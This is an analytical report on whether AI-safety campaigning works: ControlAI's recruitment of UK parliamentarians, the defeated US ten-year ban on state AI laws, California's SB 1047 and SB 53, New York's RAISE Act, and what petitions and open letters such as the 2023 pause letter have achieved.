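lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and called it "among the fastest and most resource-efficient" they had found. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on their draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism, but they chose the comparators and judged how demanding each campaign's request was.

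| Campaign | Support won | Time taken | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Signed a statement on superintelligence |
| Zero Hour | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Joined a group with broad principles |
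| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 politicians | About 3 years | Signed open letters |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months | Signed a pledge |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Pledged their votes |
| Results UK | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined all-party groups |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed an early day motion |

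ControlAI's rank depends on which legislators are counted. If only MPs are, it won about three a month, while the People's Pledge won seven and the Big Ask nearly ten. Its efficiency is not clearly exceptional either. ControlAI gained about 2.6 signatures for each month that one of its parliamentary staff worked. Zero Hour, which had one or two such staff and relied on pressure from constituents, gained between 1.9 and 3.7. The evaluation's figure for the share of all parliamentarians ControlAI has signed up, 8.9%, appears to include signatories from the devolved legislatures but leave their other members out of the total. The correct figure is closer to 7%.

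In ControlAI's favour, it had a harder subject than the other campaigns. Polls showed 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and most MPs accepted climate change long before Zero Hour asked them to do more about it, but few politicians had heard of superintelligence in 2024.

A signature can mean very different things. An early day motion lets MPs put an opinion on record, and the House almost never debates one. Joining an all-party group may show only an interest in the subject, while backing a particular bill against the party leadership can damage an MP's career. The evaluation rates ControlAI's request as "high" and the Big Ask's as "moderate-high". That seems generous to ControlAI, since its statement names no bill and asks the government to keep an existing promise.

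The Big Ask is the best British precedent for mass letter-writing. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, launched it in May 2005 to demand a law binding governments to cut emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, roughly 300 per MP, compared with 15 per MP for ControlAI's emails. The government announced a bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

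In a 2018 study cited by Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues, Neil Carter and Mike Childs argue that the letters played a pivotal role in winning over MPs, though Childs worked for Friends of the Earth and so had a stake in that conclusion. The campaign was also lucky in its timing. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and used the environment to modernise his party's image, which pushed Labour to compete. A few weeks before the government announced its bill, the Stern Review, an official study, warned that inaction would cost far more than cutting emissions. The letters probably did matter, because the campaign was demanding a binding law before either main party had promised one. But an AI campaign could send as many letters and still fail if the parties weren't competing on the issue in this way.

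### What the signatories did next

ControlAI's supporters in the House of Lords secured two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. These put the subject on the parliamentary record but did not oblige the government to act. At least one signatory has gone further than the statement. Hunt, a peer and former minister, urged Britain in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to lead the search for an international moratorium.

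The campaign first tried to change the law through an amendment to a cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, drafted the amendment, NC12, with ControlAI's help and tabled it in March 2026. It would have allowed ministers to take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. At least eight of them were on ControlAI's list of supporters by May, so some supporters do more than sign the statement.

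Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the amendment would also help if someone were developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. The amendment's text doesn't support that claim. It only covered emergencies involving a system already available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so a model still in development would not have counted.

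MPs never voted on NC12. When they finished with the bill on 16 June, they voted on only three amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The government defeated each by at least 84 votes, so NC12 would almost certainly have lost too.

TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, another signatory, later proposed a similar last-resort power in the Lords. The government rejected a kill switch, but on 19 October it tabled its own amendment to help it find out how AI cyber security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Parliamentary pressure may have contributed to this concession, but the July breach is a simpler explanation, because it gave ministers a serious incident of this kind to worry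 about.

On 8 September, Sobel also introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. It would ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain, restrict the "precursors" that could lead to it, and require the government to seek an international ban. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or evade human authorities. Unlike the American ban, this definition doesn't compare AI with people across "most domains", but developers would find it just as hard to apply in advance.

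This was a private member's bill, introduced by a backbencher without government support, and such bills rarely become law. MPs were due to debate its principles on 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further. The government had already told the 70 parliamentarians that a ban was not the right approach.

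Burnham sounded more worried by the end of November. He told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, set up a Cabinet committee on the subject, and promised to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails he wants other countries to accept, which do not include a ban on superintelligence. It attributes his concern to recent conversations with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, and with the heads of AI companies. The campaign may have made it politically easier for him to speak out, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

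Events also moved politicians whom ControlAI had not signed up. The former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones, who was not on the group's list in May, called for a treaty on superintelligence in September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that he did so after two Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could kill everyone.

Ministers matter more than backbenchers here, because the government controls most of the time for legislation in the Commons. AI companies have much better access to ministers than campaigners do. From official disclosures covering October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, but only about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 in total.

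The comparison helps explain how a group can win over dozens of backbenchers without changing government policy. It is not entirely fair, though, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers, and many of the companies' meetings were presumably about investment rather than safety.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method in Canada, where one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. lgonza and the co-author say that these meetings led to several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. That is plausible, but committees choose their subjects for many reasons, and holding a hearing doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law.

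In the United States, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 offices in a similar period, with the equivalent of just over one full-time employee. Miotti adds in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI has shared a draft ban with offices in both parties. It isn't clear whether Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar used the draft for their own bill, which goes further than ControlAI wanted by also pausing other advanced AI.

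### The letter to Google DeepMind

Legislators can put pressure on a company without passing a law. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise to be open about how it tests its models for serious risks. Google and other companies had made voluntary commitments to do this at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took more than a month to publish detailed safety results.

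Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside testers, including the AI Security Institute, had checked the model. The letter gave the company some bad publicity, but the company faced no penalty for ignoring it, because the Seoul commitments are not law. The letter's signatories included Baroness Kidron and Lord Browne, who also back ControlAI's statement, so adding the two groups' totals would exaggerate how many parliamentarians AI campaigners have won over.

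## Has public pressure decided whether an AI law passed?

Public pressure probably helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws in 2025, though state politicians and a few Republican senators did more. It has achieved less for bills that would create new rules. Governors in California and New York vetoed or weakened AI safety bills that most voters supported in polls. In September 2026, the House of Representatives went home without voting on an AI safety bill, eight days after AI company staff warned that the technology could kill everyone.

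### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to President Trump's budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. They chose a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* points out that industry groups had failed for years to get 60 votes for a federal privacy law. The House passed the budget bill 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

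In the Senate, the ban had to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which keeps policies that have little to do with the budget out of budget bills. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving new broadband money, as Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* explains. The Senate parliamentarian allowed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the ban, agreed to a five-year version that exempted some laws, such as those on children's online safety. She abandoned the deal within about a day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

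That margin makes the opposition look broader than it was. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* calculated before the vote that four Republicans would be enough to remove the ban if every Democrat opposed it. By then, Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter against it, and two other Republicans had expressed concerns. Once the ban was bound to lose, its remaining supporters had little reason to vote for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Whether public pressure decided the outcome therefore depends on what moved those four or five Republicans.

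The dissenters argued that the ban would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to imitate musicians' voices. Tech Oversight's *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire*, a newsletter from a group that opposed the ban, quoted her and Hawley criticising the ban soon after the House acted. Fight for the Future's *Stop the AI regulation moratorium* was still connecting callers to senators' offices just before the final weekend, but those late calls can't explain why Blackburn and Hawley first opposed the ban.

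Calls could have affected Blackburn's last-minute reversal, though. Child-safety groups attacked her compromise, and Obsolete reported that the compromise's exemptions seemed not to protect the laws they were meant to. When she withdrew from it, she said the text could let big technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. Advocacy groups had been making those arguments for weeks, but calls may have made them more persuasive to her. No public count of the calls appears to exist, so nobody outside her office can tell whether they did.

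The opposition from state officials is much better documented. Forty attorneys general from both parties warned that the ban would cancel laws against sexual deepfakes and automated phone scams. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a letter signed by 260 state legislators, of whom 130 were Republicans, 129 were Democrats and one was an independent. Many Republican governors also objected, as did the National Conference of State Legislatures, which restated its objection a week before the vote (NCSL, 2025).

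These officials would probably have objected even if no citizen had called, because the ban would have taken away their powers. They also made it easier for Republican senators to oppose the ban, since a senator could side with her state's governor without seeming to side with the Democrats. *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, MacKenzie's statement for a group that campaigned against the ban, lists governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups and lawmakers as the ban's opponents.

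The ban failed despite industry spending. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has funded, told reporters it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting it, and a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly pushed for it too. But the industry was not fully united. One technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the larger companies had feared a blanket ban would look greedy, and Anthropic's chief executive opposed it in print.

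A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that voters opposed the ban by about three to one. That opposition made the ban easier to vote against. But similar majorities have failed to get AI bills passed, so the state officials are the more likely explanation for the result.

### Preemption after the 99–1 vote

Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported the day after the vote that the industry would probably keep lobbying for preemption. The table shows the main attempts at preemption since then.

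| Date | Route | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Annual defence bill | Congress left preemption out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | In force, though critics dispute the president's authority |
| March 2026 | White House plan for a national law | Congress has not enacted it |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft with a three-year freeze | Its authors split it into separate bills |
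| July 2026 | Policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | In committee while one author rewrites it |

The defence-bill attempt began on 17 November 2025, when reports said that House Republican leaders were considering it. Trump endorsed the idea the next day, according to the Center for American Progress. When Congress would not go along, he signed an executive order on 11 December. Cruz stood beside him in the Oval Office as he signed it, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

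The order required the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, a penalty close to the one Cruz had proposed and the Senate had rejected. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC considers the order unlawful. Citizens have much less leverage over an executive order than over a Senate amendment, because there is no vote to influence and this president cannot run again.

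States can also weaken their own AI laws without being overruled. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. Before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 with a version that EPIC says drops many of its safety and testing requirements. So people who helped defeat federal preemption could still lose the state law they were defending.

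Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported that the June 2026 draft had a Republican and a Democratic author, which made it harder to oppose. More than 130 groups opposed it, and in November its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stronger laws. The groups may well have influenced her, but Democrats had also just won both chambers, so she no longer needed the clause overriding state laws, which was mainly useful for winning Republican votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* also notes that most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed.

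### California: a veto, then a weaker law

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made the largest AI developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep a way to shut their models down. The legislature passed it in August by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians on the bill three times that summer and found 59% to 70% in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28% in favour and 46% against. In its question, the Chamber told respondents that the bill could impose tens of millions of dollars in fines on small start-ups and drive jobs out of the state. Both sides had an interest in the answer, but the size of the gap suggests that many voters had no firm opinion. A governor who sees support change this much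 with the wording has little reason to fear a backlash.

The bill's opponents were more influential than its supporters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all fought it, and so did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Obsolete attributes the veto largely to this combination. Pelosi and her colleagues were particularly useful to the industry because their opposition let a Democratic governor reject a Democratic bill without breaking with his party. The bill's supporters included Musk and many Hollywood actors, and after Wiener amended it, Anthropic moved from criticising it to saying that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

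Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller models used in risky settings could be just as dangerous. That can't be the whole explanation, because a year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models.

The main difference was what SB 53 required of the companies. Wiener dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, audits and provisions on liability for harm, and built the new bill around disclosure. He drew on a report by experts Newsom had appointed after the veto. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, and other companies objected less fiercely than they had to SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto. By then, the Senate had also rejected the federal ban that would have blocked such a law.

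There is little sign that ordinary Californians pressed harder in 2025 than in 2024. The bill got weaker, companies resisted it less, and the governor changed his mind. Public support may have helped bring about the second attempt, since Wiener would have had less reason to revive an unpopular idea. But it did not save the parts of the first bill that the industry most disliked.

### New York: a law, but not the one that passed

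New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with more than two-thirds of both chambers in favour. Governor Kathy Hochul then had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. According to Obsolete, supporters feared that the state's two US senators, Chuck Schumer and Kirsten Gillibrand, would press her to veto it, as Pelosi had pressed Newsom. Neither senator had taken a position on the federal ban when it was before the Senate. A political consultant told Obsolete that the industry had made such pressure harder to apply by demanding a ban on all state AI rules, because national Democrats did not want to appear to side with Cruz.

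Hochul's office proposed replacing most of the bill with language from SB 53. In December, more than 150 parents wrote to ask her to sign it unchanged. She signed it that month, but only after the sponsors had agreed to amendments, which the legislature passed in 2026.

The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The sponsors kept the bill's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new state office to oversee developers.

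Public pressure may have helped prevent a veto. Hochul faced an election in 2026, and supporters cited a poll in which more than 80% of New Yorkers backed the bill. But SB 53 and the near-unanimous vote in the state Senate would also have made a veto awkward. Trump had signed his executive order against state AI laws only days earlier, and a Democratic governor would not have wanted to look as if she had obeyed it.

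The parents' letter is a clearer test because it made a specific request, which Hochul refused. Industry groups had also asked for a bill closer to California's, and they got most of what they wanted. New York governors routinely negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, in private talks between their staff, the sponsors and lobbyists. A citizen who contacts only their own legislator has no influence at that stage.

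### Congress after the warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he no longer believed anyone could develop AI safely. Two colleagues still at the company supported him, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to Common Dreams. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him.

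Members of Congress quickly demanded action. Stan (2026) reports in *Action, not vacation* that 107 House Democrats, about half of the party's House members, asked Speaker Mike Johnson on 16 September to cancel a seven-week recess and vote on AI safeguards. According to Common Dreams, a separate letter the same day, with ten signatories including three Republicans, urged leaders to take up legislation on AI security and oversight immediately.

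The House left town that evening, a day earlier than planned. Johnson had already cancelled the last two weeks of the September session, and RedState's *House Going Home* (2026) gives its return date as 9 November.

Johnson's reasons included that the Senate was sitting on bills the House had already sent it and that members needed to campaign. Shutt reports in *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability* that Johnson said a 2024 task-force report had left Congress well prepared on AI, then said "nobody in the room knows yet" what a law should look like, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. He concluded that the companies should regulate themselves.

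The recess also had little to do with AI, and callers who wanted a vote on AI had to outweigh other reasons for leaving. Republican leaders wanted to give vulnerable members more time at home before the election. Leaving early also postponed a vote on impeaching the defence secretary, though Johnson denied that this was the purpose. CBS News' *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms* quotes Ralph Norman, a Republican who objected, as saying that the House had cancelled at least 63 scheduled voting days since this Congress began.

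Don Beyer, a Democrat who helps lead the House's AI caucus, told Boston 25 News that several AI bills had enough support to pass and that the obstacle was "very much a leadership issue". CBS News reported no consensus on a bill, so he may have been too optimistic. But if he was right, extra calls to ordinary members would have achieved little, because the Speaker decides what reaches the floor. House rules do let 218 members force a vote, but only after a bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, had almost certainly not been in committee that long.

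Senator John Kennedy planned to ask the Senate to pass his own kill-switch measure immediately, a request that a single objection can block. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

Nobody has published a total for the calls and letters Congress received about AI that autumn. On 30 September, a user of Resistbot, a service that turns text messages into letters to officials, copied most of the AI script from 5 Calls into an open letter. Resistbot's *Push for congressional regulation of AI* shows that 135 people had signed it by early October. This was one letter among many, so the figure is little help in estimating the total.

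The political leaders who acted seem to have responded to the companies. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, discussed possible legislation with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on the evening Amodei's essay came out. Trump, who had called the warnings a hoax, met AI executives on 29 September and signed a voluntary accord with them on internal controls and outside auditors. Voters' worries before an election may have made him want to be seen to act, but he imposed no binding rules on the companies.

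Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. By early December, neither chamber had voted on the Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act. If public pressure could get a safety bill passed quickly, the weeks after the election should have been a good time for it.

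Congress made progress on some AI issues. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on building permits that includes protections for households against data centres' electricity costs. Party leaders in the House also backed tighter limits on selling AI chips to China. A scandal gave that proposal extra momentum, according to Lau and colleagues.

More than two dozen House members from both parties also formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills. The 5 Calls script also asks for a dedicated AI committee, but some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against the idea because it would take work away from their own committees.

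### Why majority support is often not enough

Most Americans want Congress to regulate AI, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most* (2026). Research on other issues suggests that public support does little to guarantee that a law will pass. In the best-known study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared survey answers on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the US government then did. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. After accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens' preferences had almost no separate effect.

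That second result is more controversial than the first. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and found that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten proposals. Where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and middle-income Americans 47%. Average citizens therefore often get what they want, but it is hard to tell whether this is because they want it or because richer people do.

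Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard reviewed the wider literature in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (2024) and found that studies disagree about how much more governments respond to the rich, partly because researchers build their statistical models differently. This disagreement is a reason not to claim that research has proved citizens powerless. But the review is about whose opinions match policy, so it doesn't show whether calling or writing to lawmakers improves people's chances of getting the policy they want.

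Income may matter less for AI than for taxes, since people in more than one income group worry about AI. The bias towards the status quo matters more. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012) that state policies matched majority opinion only about half the time, and more often on issues that got more public attention. AI has had plenty of attention since July 2026, but voters can read about an issue often and still care more about something else.

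*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reported just before the election that polls showed wide distrust of AI but did not place it among the issues that decided people's votes. The exit poll seems to contradict this, but it let voters name several major factors. Its question also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of extinction would have given the same answer. A politician can satisfy the voter angry about electricity without voting for a kill switch, which may be why the data centre bill moved faster.

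Pollsters also tend to ask about regulation in general, while legislators vote on a specific text. In California, support for one bill fell by more than half when the poll question stressed its costs. Industry lobbyists can focus on removing the clause that would cost their clients most, and few voters will notice if it is cut.

### Is it easier to block a law than to pass one?

Blocking an AI law has so far been easier than passing one, although four contests are too few to establish a rule. A bill has to get through committees, two chambers and an executive, and its opponents need to stop it only once. Suppose there are five stages and the bill has a 70% chance of passing each, independently of the others. Its overall chance is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Supporters who guarantee its passage at one stage raise this to only 24%, while opponents who block it at one stage reduce it to zero.

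Most bills fail anyway, so people who campaign against a bill get credit they have not earned. The ten-year ban is better evidence than most failed bills that opposition matters, because it had already passed the House, been cleared by the parliamentarian and won the support of the president's party. Public opposition was probably part of what stopped it.

But blocking a new law helps whoever prefers the existing rules. In 2025, it helped people who wanted states to stay free to regulate AI. When California considered SB 1047, it helped the AI companies, which only had to persuade Governor Newsom to veto the bill.

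The new Congress will keep this imbalance. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that Democrats will be able to investigate, delay and block, but will not have the votes to end a filibuster or override a veto. In 2027, 41 senators could block an ordinary preemption bill. A new safety law would usually need 60 votes and the signature of a president who opposes binding rules.

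## Do petitions, open letters and consultation responses achieve anything?

A government can be required to reply to an official petition that gets enough signatures. Governments don't have to respond to open letters, and officials who run a consultation must consider the responses but can reject them. None of these has yet clearly produced a binding rule on frontier AI. The open letter most likely to have influenced a government was a single sentence published in 2023, initially signed by a few hundred prominent people.

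### What an official petition sets in motion

Any British citizen or UK resident can start a petition on the official site once five people support it, according to UK Parliament's *How petitions work*. The government replies at 10,000 signatures. At 100,000, a committee of up to 11 backbench MPs considers the petition for a debate and almost always agrees to one. The committee can also press ministers for action. But UK Parliament's *Petition debates* explains that the debates take place in Westminster Hall, away from the main chamber, and don't end with a vote on the petitioners' request.

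Few petitions get that far. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (Vidgen and Yasseri, 2019) analysed the 10,950 petitions that the site accepted between 2015 and 2017. Only 486 (4.4%) reached 10,000 signatures and 65 (0.6%) reached 100,000, while 64% got fewer than 100. The chance of reaching 10,000 varied little by subject, from about 3% to 6% across ten broad topics.

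On an earlier version of the UK government's petition site, half of 19,789 petitions got only one signature, and *Rapid rise and decay in petition signing* (2013) concludes that the first day was crucial to any kind of success. This favours groups that can email thousands of supporters at once. ControlAI has about 50,000 British subscribers, so one in five would have to sign a petition for it to get the 10,000 signatures needed for a government reply from its subscribers alone.

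Americans no longer have a federal equivalent. The White House ran a petition site from 2011 until 2021, and *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017) reports that only 1.6% of its publicly visible petitions got enough signatures for an official review.

Petitions sometimes precede a change in the law. UK Parliament's *Petitions that helped lead to change* includes a 2015 petition for a sugar tax, which gained over 150,000 signatures, and repeated petitions to make pet theft a specific crime, which Parliament did in 2024. Parliament runs the petitions site and picked these examples, so they are weak evidence that petitions caused the changes. A celebrity chef also campaigned for the sugar tax, and the government's own health advisers supported it.

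In 2007, 1.8 million people signed a petition against road pricing. *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014) notes that many people thought it helped persuade the UK government to reverse its policy. Yet a 2016 petition for a second Brexit referendum drew 4.15 million signatures, and no such referendum was held. Ministers could drop the road-pricing plan themselves, but a new referendum needed a majority in Parliament.

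The European Citizens' Initiative has a much higher threshold of a million signatures within a year, including a minimum number in each of at least seven EU countries. The European Commission must then explain what it will do, but it doesn't have to propose a law. An initiative to ban biometric mass surveillance, such as facial recognition in public places, closed in 2022 with fewer than 100,000 signatures. The EU's AI Act restricted some of these practices anyway. The organisers had also lobbied members of the European Parliament directly, so the petition's failure is a poor measure of what their campaign achieved.

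### AI petitions in Britain

At least two AI petitions on the official site have passed 10,000 signatures, and neither is about losing control of AI. One asked the government to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they use to train their models. UK Parliament's *Protect creators' rights* gives the petition's final total as 14,048.

Parallel Parliament's *Protect creators' rights* (2026) shows that the petition opened on 29 April, and the government replied by citing a review it had already announced in March 2026. The petitioners therefore received a written explanation of existing policy. A similar recommendation from a parliamentary committee did not change policy either. Ministers agreed with the committee's aims but warned that disclosure could be costly for smaller companies or push AI training overseas, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and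 copyright report*.

The head of a designers' group that backed the petition called 10,000 signatures "not enough" and said it needed 100,000 to be taken seriously (ACID's *Government responds to petition on AI to protect creators' rights*). Reaching 100,000 would probably have secured a debate, which might have embarrassed ministers but could not have forced them to change policy.

The larger petition is about the environment. Pownall's *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres* asks the government to consider whether to restrict or halt new sites. It passed 10,000 signatures within three days of opening in October 2026 and had 28,882 by 22 November, when the government had yet to reply. The petitions website also shows how many people signed in each constituency. The average for this petition was about 44, enough for an MP to notice if their office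 checks.

Petitions about more advanced AI have started far more slowly. *Seek a global ban on superintelligence* (Woolley) had 63 signatures in June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. *Convene relevant parties to seek agreement on international regulation of AI* (Bradley, 2026) happened to open on 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, and had 41 signatures the next morning. Both counts may have grown since. *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* (UK Parliament), which cited a Nobel laureate's warning about extinction, closed with 85.

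This gap fits the British message trial in which messages about environmental harms moved people to act far more than messages about extinction did. It may also reflect how well each organiser could publicise a petition, since collecting 10,000 signatures in three days requires help with publicity.

Officials reject some petitions before they open for signatures. They rejected one for a global pause because UK Parliament accepts only petitions about things for which the government or Parliament is directly responsible. UK Parliament's *Prevent the development of artificial general super intelligence* records that they rejected another, for an international coalition against superintelligence, because its request was unclear. Woolley wanted much the same thing, but he asked the government to "seek a global agreement", which a British minister can do.

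Petitions on other websites don't count towards the thresholds. *Regulate Artificial Intelligence Now*, run by 38 Degrees on its campaign site, passed 10,000 signatures, but ministers have no duty to answer it. Nobody has a duty to answer Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* either. This US letter supporting the Sanders bill, which 645 people had signed by 18 September 2026, is closer to a form message than to an official petition.

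### Four open letters

The best-known open letters on AI differ in who signed them and in how much they demanded.

| Letter | Signatories | Demand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No leading company announced such a pause |
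| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A few hundred experts and executives at first, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | That the world treat extinction risk from AI as a priority | Britain hosted a summit on AI safety and set up a testing institute that November |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 100,000 people, including scientists, faith leaders and politicians of left and right | A ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it | Legislators introduced bans in Britain and the United States in September 2026, but neither had passed by early December |
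| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI industry insiders | A US-led international body to slow AI development deliberately | Three company chiefs called for a slower pace in September, but governments had not created the body |

The pause letter got enormous publicity, but it had more effect on the debate than on the companies. In April 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he criticised the letter and did not promise to stop other work. Musk founded a competing AI company that year. A group of European legislators negotiating the AI Act cited the letter when they called for an international summit, and the 38 Degrees petition used the call for a pause as an argument for regulation.

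There is stronger evidence that the extinction statement influenced a government. Rishi Sunak, then the British Prime Minister, quoted it in a speech shortly before the November summit. But he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before it was published, and they could have persuaded him then. The summit produced only voluntary commitments, which is less than most campaigners want.

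The October 2025 statement called for a ban instead of just expressing general concern. Miotti, whose group ControlAI supported it, points to signatories as different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Eleven months later, legislators in both countries proposed laws with the same aim. But ControlAI wrote the British bill, and the Hugging Face breach happened in between, so it is hard to give the signatures much credit for the proposals.

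The statement did not stop any company from pursuing superintelligence. Hunt notes that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined. If his competitors think the same way, they can all sincerely favour a pause without any company starting one. A letter to the companies does not solve this problem, because signing it does not oblige anyone to act, even if the others sign too.

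The letter "Pacing the Frontier" was addressed to the US government, which could at least bind every American company at once. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* describes widespread support for the letter among people in the industry. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed a slowdown in September, they used the letter's word, "pacing". They may have taken the language from the letter, along with some assurance that their staff would approve, but Coxon's resignation better explains why they spoke that week. President Trump responded with a voluntary accord that includes nothing like an international regulator.

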